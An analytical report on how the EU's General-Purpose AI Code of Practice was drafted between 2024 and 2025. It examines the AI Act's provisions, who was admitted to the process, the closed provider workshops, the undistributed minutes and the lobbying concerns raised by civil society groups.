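# Unequal stakeholder access in drafting the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

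## What the Code of Practice is and who had a stake in it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is a voluntary document that developers of large AI models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than a thousand stakeholders, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern every developer of a general-purpose model, while its chapter on safety and security concerns only the few that build the most advanced ones.

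Everyone admitted to the process could comment on the drafts, in online meetings and in writing. The developers could also meet the experts in workshops that other participants could not attend. Much of the controversy over the Code is about whether this extra access was a sensible way to consult the companies that would have to follow the rules, or an unfair advantage in shaping rules meant to restrain them. The AI Act gives some support to both views.

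### What the law requires of model providers

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. Large language models are a familiar example. A model provider is the company or other body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. A downstream provider builds someone else's model into its own AI system. For example, a software firm might sell a legal research tool that runs on another company's language model.

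The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out four duties for all model providers. They must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the authorities on request. They must give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting the notices that rightsholders (authors, publishers, performers and other copyright owners) use to withhold their works from automated data mining. They must also publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

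Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate further models case by case. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page lists additional duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intrusion.

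These articles leave key terms open to interpretation. Cybersecurity must be "adequate", the training summary "sufficiently detailed", and the evaluation in line with "the state of the art". MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* recounts how the drafters turned the general duty to have a copyright policy into specific commitments to keep known piracy websites out of data collection and to respect robots.txt, a file website owners use to tell automated crawlers what to leave alone. Such choices determine how costly the law is for developers and how much it benefits novelists and newspapers.

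### Why the detail went into a code

EU product law normally leaves such choices to harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for technical rules, committees of experts write them, and companies that follow them are legally presumed to comply. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, which Laura Caroli wrote for the Washington think tank after the first draft appeared, explains why lawmakers could not take that route. AI safety was a young field with little settled practice to write down. Few companies had the necessary expertise, and even basic practices such as a risk management system were not yet common. Standardisation also takes much longer than the twelve months between the Act's entry into force on 1 August 2024 and the date the duties were to apply.

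The legislators therefore chose a form of co-regulation, in which companies, experts and civil society work out the detail together under the supervision of a public authority. Caroli compares it to standardisation under less codified conditions, without a specific mandate or an established body to do the work. The comparison helps in judging the complaints about access. Industry experts fill most of the seats on standards committees, and civil society and trade unions have a smaller share, but the committees have settled rules of procedure, whereas the procedure for the Code had to be invented.

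### What Article 56 gives to whom

Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 56*). The article lists the subjects a code must cover and sets a deadline of 2 May 2025, but it is surprisingly vague about who writes the code.

Article 56(3) of the AI Act describes different roles for model providers and other stakeholders. The AI Office "may invite" all model providers, together with the relevant national authorities, to "participate in the drawing-up" of codes. Civil society organisations, industry, academia and other stakeholders, such as downstream providers and independent experts, "may support the process". The first role is plainly larger, and anyone defending separate workshops for providers can start from that difference in wording,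 as the AI Office did. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), which opened the process, invited providers to the workshops as the "main addressees" of the Code and cited Article 56. The article does not contain that phrase, but it is a fair inference from paragraph 7, under which the AI Office may ask model providers to adhere to a code.

The privilege is limited, however, because "may invite" gives no provider a right to an invitation. The paragraph also lists "industry" and downstream providers in the same sentence as civil society, rather than separating business from the public interest. A start-up building on another company's model therefore had no stronger claim under the text than a children's rights group. The independent experts, who ultimately wrote the Code, are listed only among the supporters.

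Paragraph 4, by contrast, requires the AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, to aim for codes that take "due account of the needs and interests of all interested parties, including affected persons". It does not rank model providers above other parties, so a drafter could not dismiss a publisher's objection on the ground that publishers do not sign the Code. Affected persons include people who feel the effects of these models whether or not any organisation speaks for them. Their interests count, but paragraph 3 gives them no role by name, and the article does not specify how anyone is to find out what those interests are.

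Paragraphs 3 and 4 of Article 56 do not strictly contradict each other. Paragraph 3 concerns roles in making a code and paragraph 4 concerns its content, so a process could give providers more access and still produce a text that is fair to everybody. But drafters can hardly weigh an interest properly if they hear it explained for two minutes in a large online meeting and a competing one at length in a small workshop. This seems a better form of the critics' argument than the one in MediaLaws, which says the process contradicted what it describes as a call in Article 56 for the "involvement of all interested parties". Those words are not in the article. Paragraph 4 requires the authorities only to aim for consideration, which is itself less than involvement.

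Recital 116 in the Act's preamble, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 116* page, also gives providers a stronger role than civil society. Providers "could be invited to participate", while the AI Office "could, where appropriate, consult" civil society. But the recital's stated aim is for codes to reflect a diverse set of perspectives.

Neither paragraph sets a procedure. Article 56 has no rule on how many meetings to hold, who may attend them, how long people have to comment, whether anyone must answer the comments or publish minutes, or whether all participants must see a draft at the same time. It is therefore hard to argue that the provider workshops either broke the law or were required by it. The AI Office chose to hold them. Lawmakers could have been more precise when they later amended Article 56, but the Digital Omnibus on AI (Council of the European Union,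 2026) rewrote paragraph 6, on the assessment of codes, and left paragraphs 3 and 4 unchanged.

### What a signature is worth

A provider that signs the Code can cite it as evidence of compliance with Articles 53 and 55, once the authorities have judged the Code adequate. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, and that signatories benefit from "increased trust". A provider that opts out of a chapter loses the advantage for that chapter. Providers that do not sign must demonstrate another adequate means of compliance for the Commission to assess, and this assessment is likely to be slower and less predictable.

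Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act reserve the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, though commentators sometimes say that signing the Code also creates one. Kutterer and Karathanasis (2025) do so in *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, as does MediaLaws in substance. Caroli says more carefully that the Code has similar effects, but that the law cannot call them a presumption of conformity. Signing still has considerable practical benefit. Kutterer and Karathanasis point out that the Commission takes commitments under a code into account when it sets fines, which can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them, including through fines, began a year later, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models*.

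Providers had reasons to want a code, but the AI Office also needed them to sign it. Unlike an ordinary regulation, a voluntary code is close to worthless if the main developers refuse to sign, so they could use the threat of refusal as leverage while the text was still open. Kutterer and Karathanasis write that if refusal were widespread, companies that had accepted higher standards would face closer scrutiny than those that had declined them. Under the AI Office's call, model providers were to have the opportunity at the closing plenary, the last meeting of all participants, to say whether they envisaged using the Code. In July 2025 PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that Meta would not sign.

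Providers' leverage had limits. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could impose common rules of its own. Under the original paragraph 6, it could also give a code "general validity" across the Union. The Act never defined that term, which Kutterer and Karathanasis read as a possible way to bind companies that had not signed. The 2026 amendment dropped this provision. Above all, the duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply to signatories and non-signatories alike, so providers could bargain only over how demanding and specific the Code's commitments would be.

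Only the providers could refuse to sign the Code. Civil society organisations and rightsholders could offer expertise and arguments, and complain in public. In November 2024, after the first draft, Caroli predicted that the most relevant exchanges would happen in the provider workshops and that the drafters would take the providers' feedback very seriously, since the providers would have to implement the rules. This prediction is not evidence of what the providers later obtained.

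### Who took part

The AI Office is part of the Commission, and the Act's references to the Office mean the Commission. The Office designed the drafting process, decided who was eligible to join and supervises the companies to which the Code applies. Together with the AI Board, it also had to judge whether the finished text was adequate. These tasks gave it an interest in a code that companies would sign, but also in one that it could enforce.

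The AI Board is made up of representatives of the member states. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, national governments followed the drafting through the Board. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission alone assesses codes, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

The chairs (here including the vice-chairs) were the 13 experts who led the thematic working groups and wrote the drafts. The AI Office appointed them from academics and other independent experts who had volunteered, based on their expertise, ability to do the job and independence. They were unpaid. According to the call, their main task was to synthesise what participants submitted, and participants were asked to look for common ground. The call provided for no vote, so the chairs had to choose when two groups wanted opposite things.

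The participants came from six groups, and the call had four sets of admission rules for them. Downstream providers and other industry organisations shared one set, and civil society organisations and rightsholders' bodies shared another.

| Group | Who belongs to it | What it had at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Developers of general-purpose models with existing or planned operations in the EU | They carry the duties and can sign the Code |
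| Downstream providers | Companies that build someone else's model into their own AI system | They depend on the information that model providers must give them |
| Other industry organisations | Trade associations and similar bodies | Effects of the Code on their members' business |
| Civil society organisations | Non-commercial groups that represent a public or social interest, such as digital rights or children's rights | Which risks to people and their rights providers must look for and reduce |
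| Rightsholders | Owners of copyright in works that may serve as training material, mostly through representative bodies | The copyright policy, and how much they can learn about training content |
| Academics and independent experts | Individuals with relevant expertise, taking part in their own name | No duties under the Code; they contribute knowledge |

According to Caroli's figures, model providers made up 4% of the participants at the start, compared with 21% for industry and more than two-thirds for academics and individual experts. The providers' influence therefore did not come from their numbers.

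### Milestones

- Kick-off plenary: 30 September 2024
- First draft: 14 November 2024
- Second draft: 19 December 2024
- Third draft: 11 March 2025
- Final text: 10 July 2025

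## How the drafting was opened to a thousand participants, July to September 2024

### The first plan and the letter against it

In the early summer of 2024 the Commission seems to have planned a much smaller process. According to Euractiv's *Inside the EU Commission’s rush to build codes of practice*, model providers would be "in the driver's seat" when drafting the codes that they could later use to show compliance. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Will European Commission let AI providers write their own rules?* summarises a Euractiv podcast that also mentioned a consulting firm, but the summary is unclear on whether the consultants or the companies would write the codes. It reports that civil society groups feared industry self-regulation and found the AI Office's workings opaque.

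In early July, a group of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) wrote to the Commission, concerned that it meant to "initially involve only interested providers", who could then define practices on their own terms. The signatories included Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, and Axel Voss, who had negotiated on it for the centre-right group. They asked for an "inclusive process" involving companies, civil society, academia and other interested parties. They warned that letting dominant companies influence the work "in an isolated way" would produce a narrow and short-sighted result. Publyon, a public affairs consultancy, describes the letter as unpublished, so this account relies on press quotations, chiefly those in ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024).

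The word "initially" suggests that the Commission did not intend to exclude others permanently. Publyon, citing Euractiv, also mentions a plan to consult civil society organisations. The dispute was therefore mainly about who would take part first and who would write the draft. This mattered because people who join after a first draft exists spend most of their time reacting to other people's choices.

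Thierry Breton, the commissioner then responsible, replied to the MEPs' letter that participation would be based on an open call. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU’s AI Office to make open call for help*, reported the reply on 11 July and expected the call as early as the following week. The AI Office published it on 30 July. ANSA presented the call as a turning point after the letter, and CSIS likewise writes that the Office first had a closed process in mind and opened it after public and political pressure. But Breton replied so quickly that the Commission may already have been changing course when the letter arrived.

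The MEPs got most of what they are quoted as asking for. Civil society, academics and rightsholders could join from the start, and everyone could submit views before the first draft. The AI Office also put independent chairs in charge of drafting, which the MEPs are not quoted as requesting. But it kept a separate channel for model providers, so it did not fully meet the objection to companies exerting influence in isolation. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain later called the outcome a possible compromise. In his view, quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, the Office had included civil society, though the law did not require it, and had given providers direct access in return.

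Kai Zenner, who ran Voss's parliamentary office, and Cornelia Kutterer, managing director of the consultancy Considerati, reached a similar verdict in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation* (2024), while applications were still being processed. They called the design sound but expected providers to "still dominate the drafting process" because of their additional workshops. They traced the design to the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. Many auditors of that code's first version, from 2018, thought companies had committed to too little, too late. The Commission then brought in civil society and pressed the participants to appoint an independent academic as chair. Zenner and Kutterer therefore put their hopes for a balanced AI code in the chairs, whose independence would have to offset the companies' extra access.

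### How the call divided the work

The European AI Office planned for nine months of drafting, ending in April 2025. All admitted participants would form one plenary, which would meet online and divide into four working groups:

- Working Group 1: transparency and copyright
- Working Group 2: identifying and assessing systemic risks
- Working Group 3: technical measures to reduce those risks
- Working Group 4: risk management and governance inside the companies

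Participants could join as many groups as they liked, provided they followed the work actively. This helped organisations with staff to spare more than others. A publishers' association could find nearly everything it cared about in the first group. A digital rights organisation concerned with discrimination had reason to follow the other three, because one covered identifying risks, the next covered countermeasures, and the last covered who in the company was responsible for them. Farrell and Shamir (2024), in *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*, add that each organisation could have only one representative present, so a large company such as Google could not fill the meeting with its own people.

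The first draft would be based on the public consultation, and three drafting rounds would follow. In each round, participants could comment during the working group meeting or in writing within two weeks. The final Code was to reflect the submissions "as far as possible" while implementing the law convincingly. An outside contractor would help with logistics and with consolidating the input. This was a smaller job than the drafting role described in the early press reports, but condensing hundreds of comments would still give the contractor some influence over what the drafters read.

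Model providers would take part in all of this and also attend dedicated workshops with the chairs in each round. The AI Office undertook to "ensure transparency into these discussions, such as by drawing-up meeting minutes" and making them available to all plenary participants. Farrell and Shamir read this as a commitment to share minutes, as most readers would. Strictly read, the Office committed to transparency and gave minutes as an example of how to provide it. But because the Office had named a specific document and said who would receive it, participants could reasonably expect to get it.

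The call also allowed for workshops on issues that participants needed to understand better, and it did not reserve these for any group. The AI Office could therefore have arranged small meetings with rightsholders or children's rights groups from the start without changing its published design.

### Who could get in

Applicants had 26 days in the middle of the European summer holidays to express interest, with a deadline of 25 August. Every organisation had to be in the Transparency Register, the EU's public database of bodies that seek to influence its policy. The other conditions depended on the type of applicant.

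| Applicant | Required link to the EU | What else it had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Existing or planned operations | Evidence for their own assessment that they met the Act's definition of a provider |
| Downstream providers and other industry organisations | Existing or planned operations | A legitimate interest in the Code |
| Civil society and rightsholders' organisations | An establishment or physical presence | A legitimate interest, and that they represented a group the Code would affect |
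| Academics and other independent experts | None | Expertise in at least one working group's subject |
| Related organisations with relevant expertise | None | Expertise in at least one working group's subject |

Civil society and rightsholders faced the strictest conditions. A trade association could prove its link to the EU with a partnership or commercial agreement there, and a company with no European business could show that it was taking genuine steps to set one up. A civil society organisation had to be physically present in the EU already. The AI Office reasoned that the Code affects such organisations only if they are present in the Union. This is reasonable for a group that speaks for its own members, but less convincing for rightsholders, because the books of an American authors' guild's members may well be in the training data of a model sold in Europe, even if the guild has no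 European office.

The requirement to be representative also had no equivalent for business. A software company that built on someone else's model could apply in its own name, but a publisher or photographers' cooperative could apply only if it represented a wider group. The Office encouraged those that did not to work through a representative organisation. There is a practical case for the rule, because Europe has many publishers and their associations can speak for most of them. But it meant that many of the people affected could reach the drafters only through an association, which had to agree on a position with its members before it could comment, and two weeks left little time to do so.

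Model providers could join the workshops if they met the legal definition, which they assessed for themselves. They had to supply evidence, and the AI Office checked all applications against this and public information. The test was not very demanding, since the Office treated a model as general-purpose if it had at least a billion parameters and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, and many start-ups had models of that size.

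Academics and independent experts had the easiest route. They could live anywhere and joined as individuals rather than as representatives of their employers. The call required candidates for the chair positions, but not ordinary expert participants, to declare their interests. A professor who had a consultancy contract with an AI company and one who advised a campaign group would both have counted as academics. Organisations with relevant expertise could use the same route, so a research institute or AI safety think tank outside the EU might enter the plenary without having to represent anyone.

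Participants received no payment. This hardly mattered to large companies, which already employed people to follow EU legislation, but small associations had to take the hours from other work.

### The consultation before the first draft

On the day of the call, the AI Office also opened a public consultation, whose results were to form the basis of the first draft. The European Commission's *Commission launches consultation on the Code of Practice for general-purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2024) invited providers, other businesses, civil society representatives, rightsholders and academics to contribute. Respondents did not have to pass the plenary's admission test. The consultation was the most direct way in the whole process for an individual publisher or writer to put a view on record.

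The first complaint about time came from ten trade associations, including DOT Europe, CCIA and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU. They wrote in August that six weeks over the summer recess were too short to gather meaningful contributions from their members. Kroet (2024) reports in *Tech industry wants more time to reply to AI consultation* that they asked for at least two more weeks after the original deadline of 10 September. The consultation closed on 18 September, eight days later than planned. The deadline for joining the plenary stayed at 25 August.

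The AI Office received 427 responses to its consultation. CEPIC (2024), an association of picture agencies that attended the presentation of the first results, gives the breakdown as 32% industry, 25% rightsholders, 16% civil society and 13% academia. At least half of the respondents were start-ups or organisations with fewer than 49 employees. CEPIC also mentions more than 1,000 written submissions, and says it was invited to the plenary because of its detailed response. It appears to have confused the consultation with the call for participants, which the Office ran at the same time.

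Respondents agreed on many questions. For example, about 90% supported proper data governance as a way to reduce risk. Between 70% and 80% supported a group of items that included scraped web content and licensed works, apparently as types of training data that providers should disclose. A large majority for disclosure was to be expected, because rightsholders made up a quarter of the respondents and there are few model providers in the world. The drafters could learn from these percentages how widely respondents held a view, but not whether companies could carry it out.

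### The kick-off plenary

The plenary first met on 30 September, twelve days after the consultation closed. The meeting was online and open only to eligible applicants who had signed up by the August deadline, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Invited international observers included the OECD, UNESCO and several national AI safety institutes, CSIS reports.

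The AI Office presented the first consultation results at the meeting, and the main disagreements were already clear. CADE's *EU GPAI Code of Practice drafting sparks disagreements* reports that other stakeholders wanted providers to disclose sources such as licensed and scraped content, while providers were less willing to give information even about open datasets. The two sides also disagreed about strict measures such as third-party audits. Because the companies that would carry the duties disagreed with nearly everyone else, the chairs could not expect to settle these disputes by looking for the most common answer.

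By then the AI Office had named the chairs. Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist who directs a research foundation in Alicante, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor in Frankfurt, led the group on transparency and copyright. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on risk assessment. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner from Montreal, chaired the one on technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake of Stanford the one on governance. The call had provided for one chair to coordinate all four groups, but Farrell and Shamir list 13 names and none in that role.

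### Who was in the room

Two accounts of the plenary's composition cannot both be right about the same group of participants. CSIS puts individual experts and academics at more than two-thirds of the participants, industry at 21% and model providers at 4%. *Democracy and Electoral Processes*, from the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of organisations that support democracy abroad, states without giving a source that only 11% of participants represented civil society and nearly half came from industry.

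The most likely explanation is that CSIS's percentages cover everyone in the plenary and EPD's cover only the organisations. Six days before the kick-off, the European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024) put the response to the call at "almost 1000 organisations and individuals". A later European Commission page describes the nearly 1,000 kick-off participants as the eligible respondents to that call, with "a high number of professional organisations" among them. The total therefore mixes organisations with individuals, and a trade association with hundreds of member companies seems to count the same as one doctoral student.

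The AI Office's feedback form also treated individuals and organisations differently. The copy that ACT | The App Association (2024), a trade group, filled in for the first draft allowed replies from academics and other independent experts "in a personal capacity" and from a single point of contact for each organisation. The Office would discard replies from anybody else.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counts nearly 400 organisations in the process. If industry made up 21% of about 1,000 participants, it had about 210 places, which is slightly more than half of 400 and close to EPD's "nearly half". If EPD's percentages are shares of these organisations, its 11% for civil society would be about 44. CSIS's figures leave at most about 80 places for participants other than businesses, academics and individual experts. That is enough for 44 civil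 society organisations, but not for 110, which would be 11% of all 1,000 participants.

The 4% share of model providers also indicates that CSIS's percentages refer to the full plenary. Corporate Europe Observatory counts fifteen US companies on a reported list of those invited to the provider workshops and calls this nearly half, so the list must have had a little over thirty names. Four percent of 1,000 is 40, which is reasonably close, while 4% of 400 is only 16.

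The figures do not match exactly. With 400 organisations among 1,000 participants, individuals would make up 60% rather than more than two-thirds. CSIS's category may include some of the research institutes and think tanks that joined because of their expertise, and all the totals are rounded. EPD may also have counted rightsholders' associations as industry. A list of participants by category would resolve this. The AI Office's page links to a document on the professional organisations, but Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, told Corporate Europe Observatory that she had asked for a full list of the individual participants and never received one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen during meetings and looked them up to find possible allies. The call had said only that names "might be" published.

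Readers also cannot tell how many applicants the Office turned away, because the number who responded to the call and the number it found eligible are both given as roughly 1,000.

Later totals are higher. In July 2025 the European Commission spoke of more than 1,000 stakeholders, while the AI Office put the figure at over 1,400 in its farewell message to participants, reproduced in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *Delayed, Yet Full of Promise* (Gil Gasiola, 2025) also uses the higher number. The AI Office did not explain the difference in its message. It may have added the 427 consultation responses to the original thousand, which would give about 1,400, but this is a guess, and the sum would count bodies such as CEPIC twice.

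The admission rules probably explain why the plenary's makeup differed so much from the consultation's. Any rightsholder could reply to the consultation, and rightsholders sent a quarter of the responses. Only their representative bodies could join the plenary, where they shared the remaining 8% or so of places with civil society. Academics went from 13% of the responses to a large part of the plenary's majority, helped by a rule that admitted them as individuals. A low share of places does not by itself mean weak representation, since one authors' federation can speak for thousands of writers.

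According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were outnumbered, with only 4% of the places, but the plenary took no votes, so this could disadvantage them only if the chairs decided by counting comments. Google and the other developers also had workshops that the other 96% of participants did not attend.

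## How the plenary and the provider workshops worked, from October 2024

The chairs held their first workshop with model providers on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. The working groups met from 18 to 21 November, the week after the draft. According to the Commission's announcement, reproduced in theinternetofthings.eu's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the chairs based the draft on the written consultation and the provider workshop. Before the draft, other stakeholders had attended the kick-off plenary but had otherwise reached the chairs only in writing.

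For the second and third drafts, the AI Office scheduled the working group meetings a week before the provider workshops. The 2025 dates in this table come mostly from the tentative timeline on the European Commission's process page.

| Stage | Working groups | Provider workshops | Whole plenary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first draft | No meeting | 23 October 2024 | 30 September 2024 |
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | 18–21 November | Between 14 November and 19 December | 22 November |
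| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | 13–17 January 2025 | Week of 20 January | 27 January |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Week of 17 March | Week of 24 March | 28 March |

The March workshops are listed as the fourth on the process page, which implies that a round took place between the first and second drafts. The number of separate sessions is less certain. In December 2025, a researcher requested documents through AsktheEU, a website for such requests, and the Commission's list of the documents it held included about five sets of workshop minutes. The fifth may come from the workshop the chairs held for civil society in spring 2025.

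Providers met last, so they could respond to what others had said about a draft, but the others could respond to the providers only if somebody told them what the providers had said.

### Inside a working group

Participants could raise points about the second draft when the group on risk assessment met on Webex, a video-conferencing service, on Wednesday 15 January 2025. Each group had about 300 members, according to MediaLaws, and about ten of them could speak at a meeting if they applied for a slot in advance. In April 2025, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group with similar aims, reported that the deadline for applying could pass before participants had received the document, so they had to apply without having read it.

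An organisation without a slot could submit a question through Slido, an online tool for audience questions, and other participants could vote for it. The AI Office normally considered the ten questions with the most votes, though sources told the two groups that "controversial questions would sometimes be side-stepped".

Participants could not unmute themselves or post comments during the meeting. Dinah van der Geest, who followed the process for the fundamental rights organisation Article 19, said they could only react to speakers with emojis. The chairs also polled all participants online, but anyone who objected to the options offered had to explain this in writing.

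According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), participants in the November meetings could give verbal feedback, ask the chairs questions and answer polls. This is consistent with the campaigners' description, since a few people did speak, but most had no chance to. Each group was to meet three times, and in January the first group held separate meetings on transparency and copyright. Even if it did so in every round, there would be 15 meetings in total. With ten speakers at each, that makes 150 slots for about a thousand participants, so at least 85% of them would never have spoken in a working group.

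Much of this follows from the size of the meetings. Nobody can run an open discussion among 300 people, and organisers of large online events routinely mute the audience. Voting is a reasonable way to find questions that many participants share, but it works less well for questions that matter a great deal to a few. A photographers' association asking how an opt-out notice should stay with a copied image had to compete for votes with everyone else interested in transparency or copyright. Smaller meetings would have suited such questions better, but holding them would have taken more of the 13 unpaid chairs' time.

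### Inside a provider workshop

The AI Office described its plan for the first workshop in the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice drafting* (2024). After an opening session, one part would cover systemic risk, the subject of three of the working groups, and the other would cover transparency and copyright. The chairs would lead the discussion with guiding questions, for instance about the providers' recent consultation responses. A provider could therefore learn which of its arguments had not convinced the chairs and make its case again during the workshop. Publishers that had answered the same consultation had no comparable meeting.

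Participants met under the Chatham House rule, which allows people to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it. The rule makes it easier for a company's representative to admit that a safety test is unreliable, or to depart from the company's public position. It also makes it hard for outsiders to hold anyone to what they said.

*AI model providers to begin workshop discussions on EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2024) named OpenAI, Google and Meta among the companies invited to the "closed-door" meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl cite a fuller list with fifteen US companies, nearly half of the total, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. France's Mistral AI and Finland's SiloAI also received invitations.

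An invitation list does not show who came or who spoke. The press report *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) blurs the difference between being invited and attending, quoting the two groups as saying that the workshops "included" the fifteen US companies. Still, if each listed company sent one person, a workshop had roughly a tenth as many participants as a working group had members, so the chairs could let everybody speak and ask follow-up questions.

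Providers also lobbied outside the official process. Google met the Commission privately in January 2025, and both Google and Microsoft sent lobby papers to national governments, whose representatives had their own meetings with the chairs. Other participants could lobby this way too. The European Writers' Council, for example, sent a private complaint about the "rushed procedure" to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology policy.

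### What became of the minutes

In the July 2024 call, the AI Office mentioned minutes as one way to make the closed workshops transparent. By 11 October, it had promised to make "high-level meeting minutes" available to all plenary participants. On 19 December, eight weeks after the first workshop, the European Commission wrote that minutes "were taken and will be shared". In the 29 March 2025 version of its process page, the Commission no longer mentioned minutes and wrote only that the AI Office "is ensuring transparency into these discussions".

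A month later, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that participants had not received the minutes. They cited an unstated number of unnamed sources. This would be weak evidence on its own, but anyone who had received minutes could have refuted the claim by producing them. The Commission's published statements also fit the claim, because in December they still described sharing minutes as a future step. The list of documents from the access request shows that minutes existed. The AI Office therefore seems to have written them, as promised, but not to have distributed them while participants could still use them to comment on the drafts.

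High-level minutes under the Chatham House rule would not have identified which company had said what, but other participants might have learned from them that several providers considered a certain kind of outside testing unworkable, and why. An academic who carried out such tests could then have replied in the next round of written comments. Without minutes, it was up to the chairs to notice when a provider exaggerated a difficulty. The 13 chairs were experts and could often do this, but they could not know everything that the roughly one thousand participants knew.

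The working group meetings were more transparent, since all members could attend and the chairs summarised them for the plenary. For a later code on labelling AI-generated content, the European Commission published the working groups' minutes and a list of participants, so publishing such records was evidently feasible.

### Why a list of names mattered

Without a list of individual participants, people did not know who else was in the group and could not coordinate, as Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council told the campaigners.

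The meeting format made coordination especially useful. Because the AI Office took the questions with the most votes, ten organisations that agreed on one question had a better chance of having it taken than ten that each submitted their own version. The meetings had no chat, so participants who did not already know each other could hardly arrange this during one. Large companies needed a list less, since they already met in trade associations and could compare notes at the provider workshops.

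Despite this obstacle, civil society groups later managed to write joint letters, but participants could not easily find sympathetic individuals among the academics and experts. A writers' federation looking for a computer scientist to explain how developers could trace copyrighted works in training data had to hope that a name on the screen belonged to one. Some individuals may not have wanted their names circulated, but the AI Office could have asked them.

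### The investigation of April 2025

Most of what outsiders know about these meetings comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published on 30 April 2025. The two groups interviewed participants and analysed lobby papers, some confidential, from companies including Google and Microsoft. They concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the process and used them to weaken the Code.

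Most of the named interviewees came from civil society and rightsholders' organisations. Besides van der Geest and Pfister Fetz, they included Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. Others, including someone at an AI governance non-profit, spoke anonymously. The investigators quote no interview with a chair or a model provider. They asked the Commission and the AI Office for comment but had received no reply by publication.

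Neither group claims to be neutral. Corporate Europe Observatory describes its purpose as exposing and challenging the "privileged access and influence" of corporations. It had also taken a position on the Code before this investigation, saying in a January 2025 press release on a related study, *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), that the Code was being drafted with "significant input from Big Tech companies". Some of the witnesses were also parties to the dispute. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) confirms that the Council spoke to the investigators and says that creators and civil society were "systematically pushed aside".

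The witnesses' account of whether they could unmute themselves is still credible, because hundreds of people attended the same meetings and could have contradicted a false description. MediaLaws, which is also critical of the process, gives a compatible account and includes details that the campaigners do not mention, such as the ten speakers. The investigation is therefore good evidence of how the working groups operated. It is much weaker evidence about the provider workshops, because the civil society and rightsholders' representatives it quotes could not attend them. Lobby papers can show what a company wanted, but they cannot show why the chairs changed a sentence.

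Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, quoted by Kroet, replied that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcements, which offered providers workshops "in addition to" the discussions open to everyone. Regnier's statement is accurate only for the plenary, the working groups and the written feedback. The Commission could have made a better case by admitting the difference in access and defending it.

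### The consultants

The investigators also looked at the contractors that helped to run the process: the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. According to insiders, these contractors managed relations with stakeholders, collected questions and other input for meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. Organisations that could not get a speaking slot depended on this work to get their views across.

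All three had ties to model providers. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave the firm a partner award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already supporting the AI Office. Accenture, the consulting firm that bought Intellera in April 2024, called itself a key partner of companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

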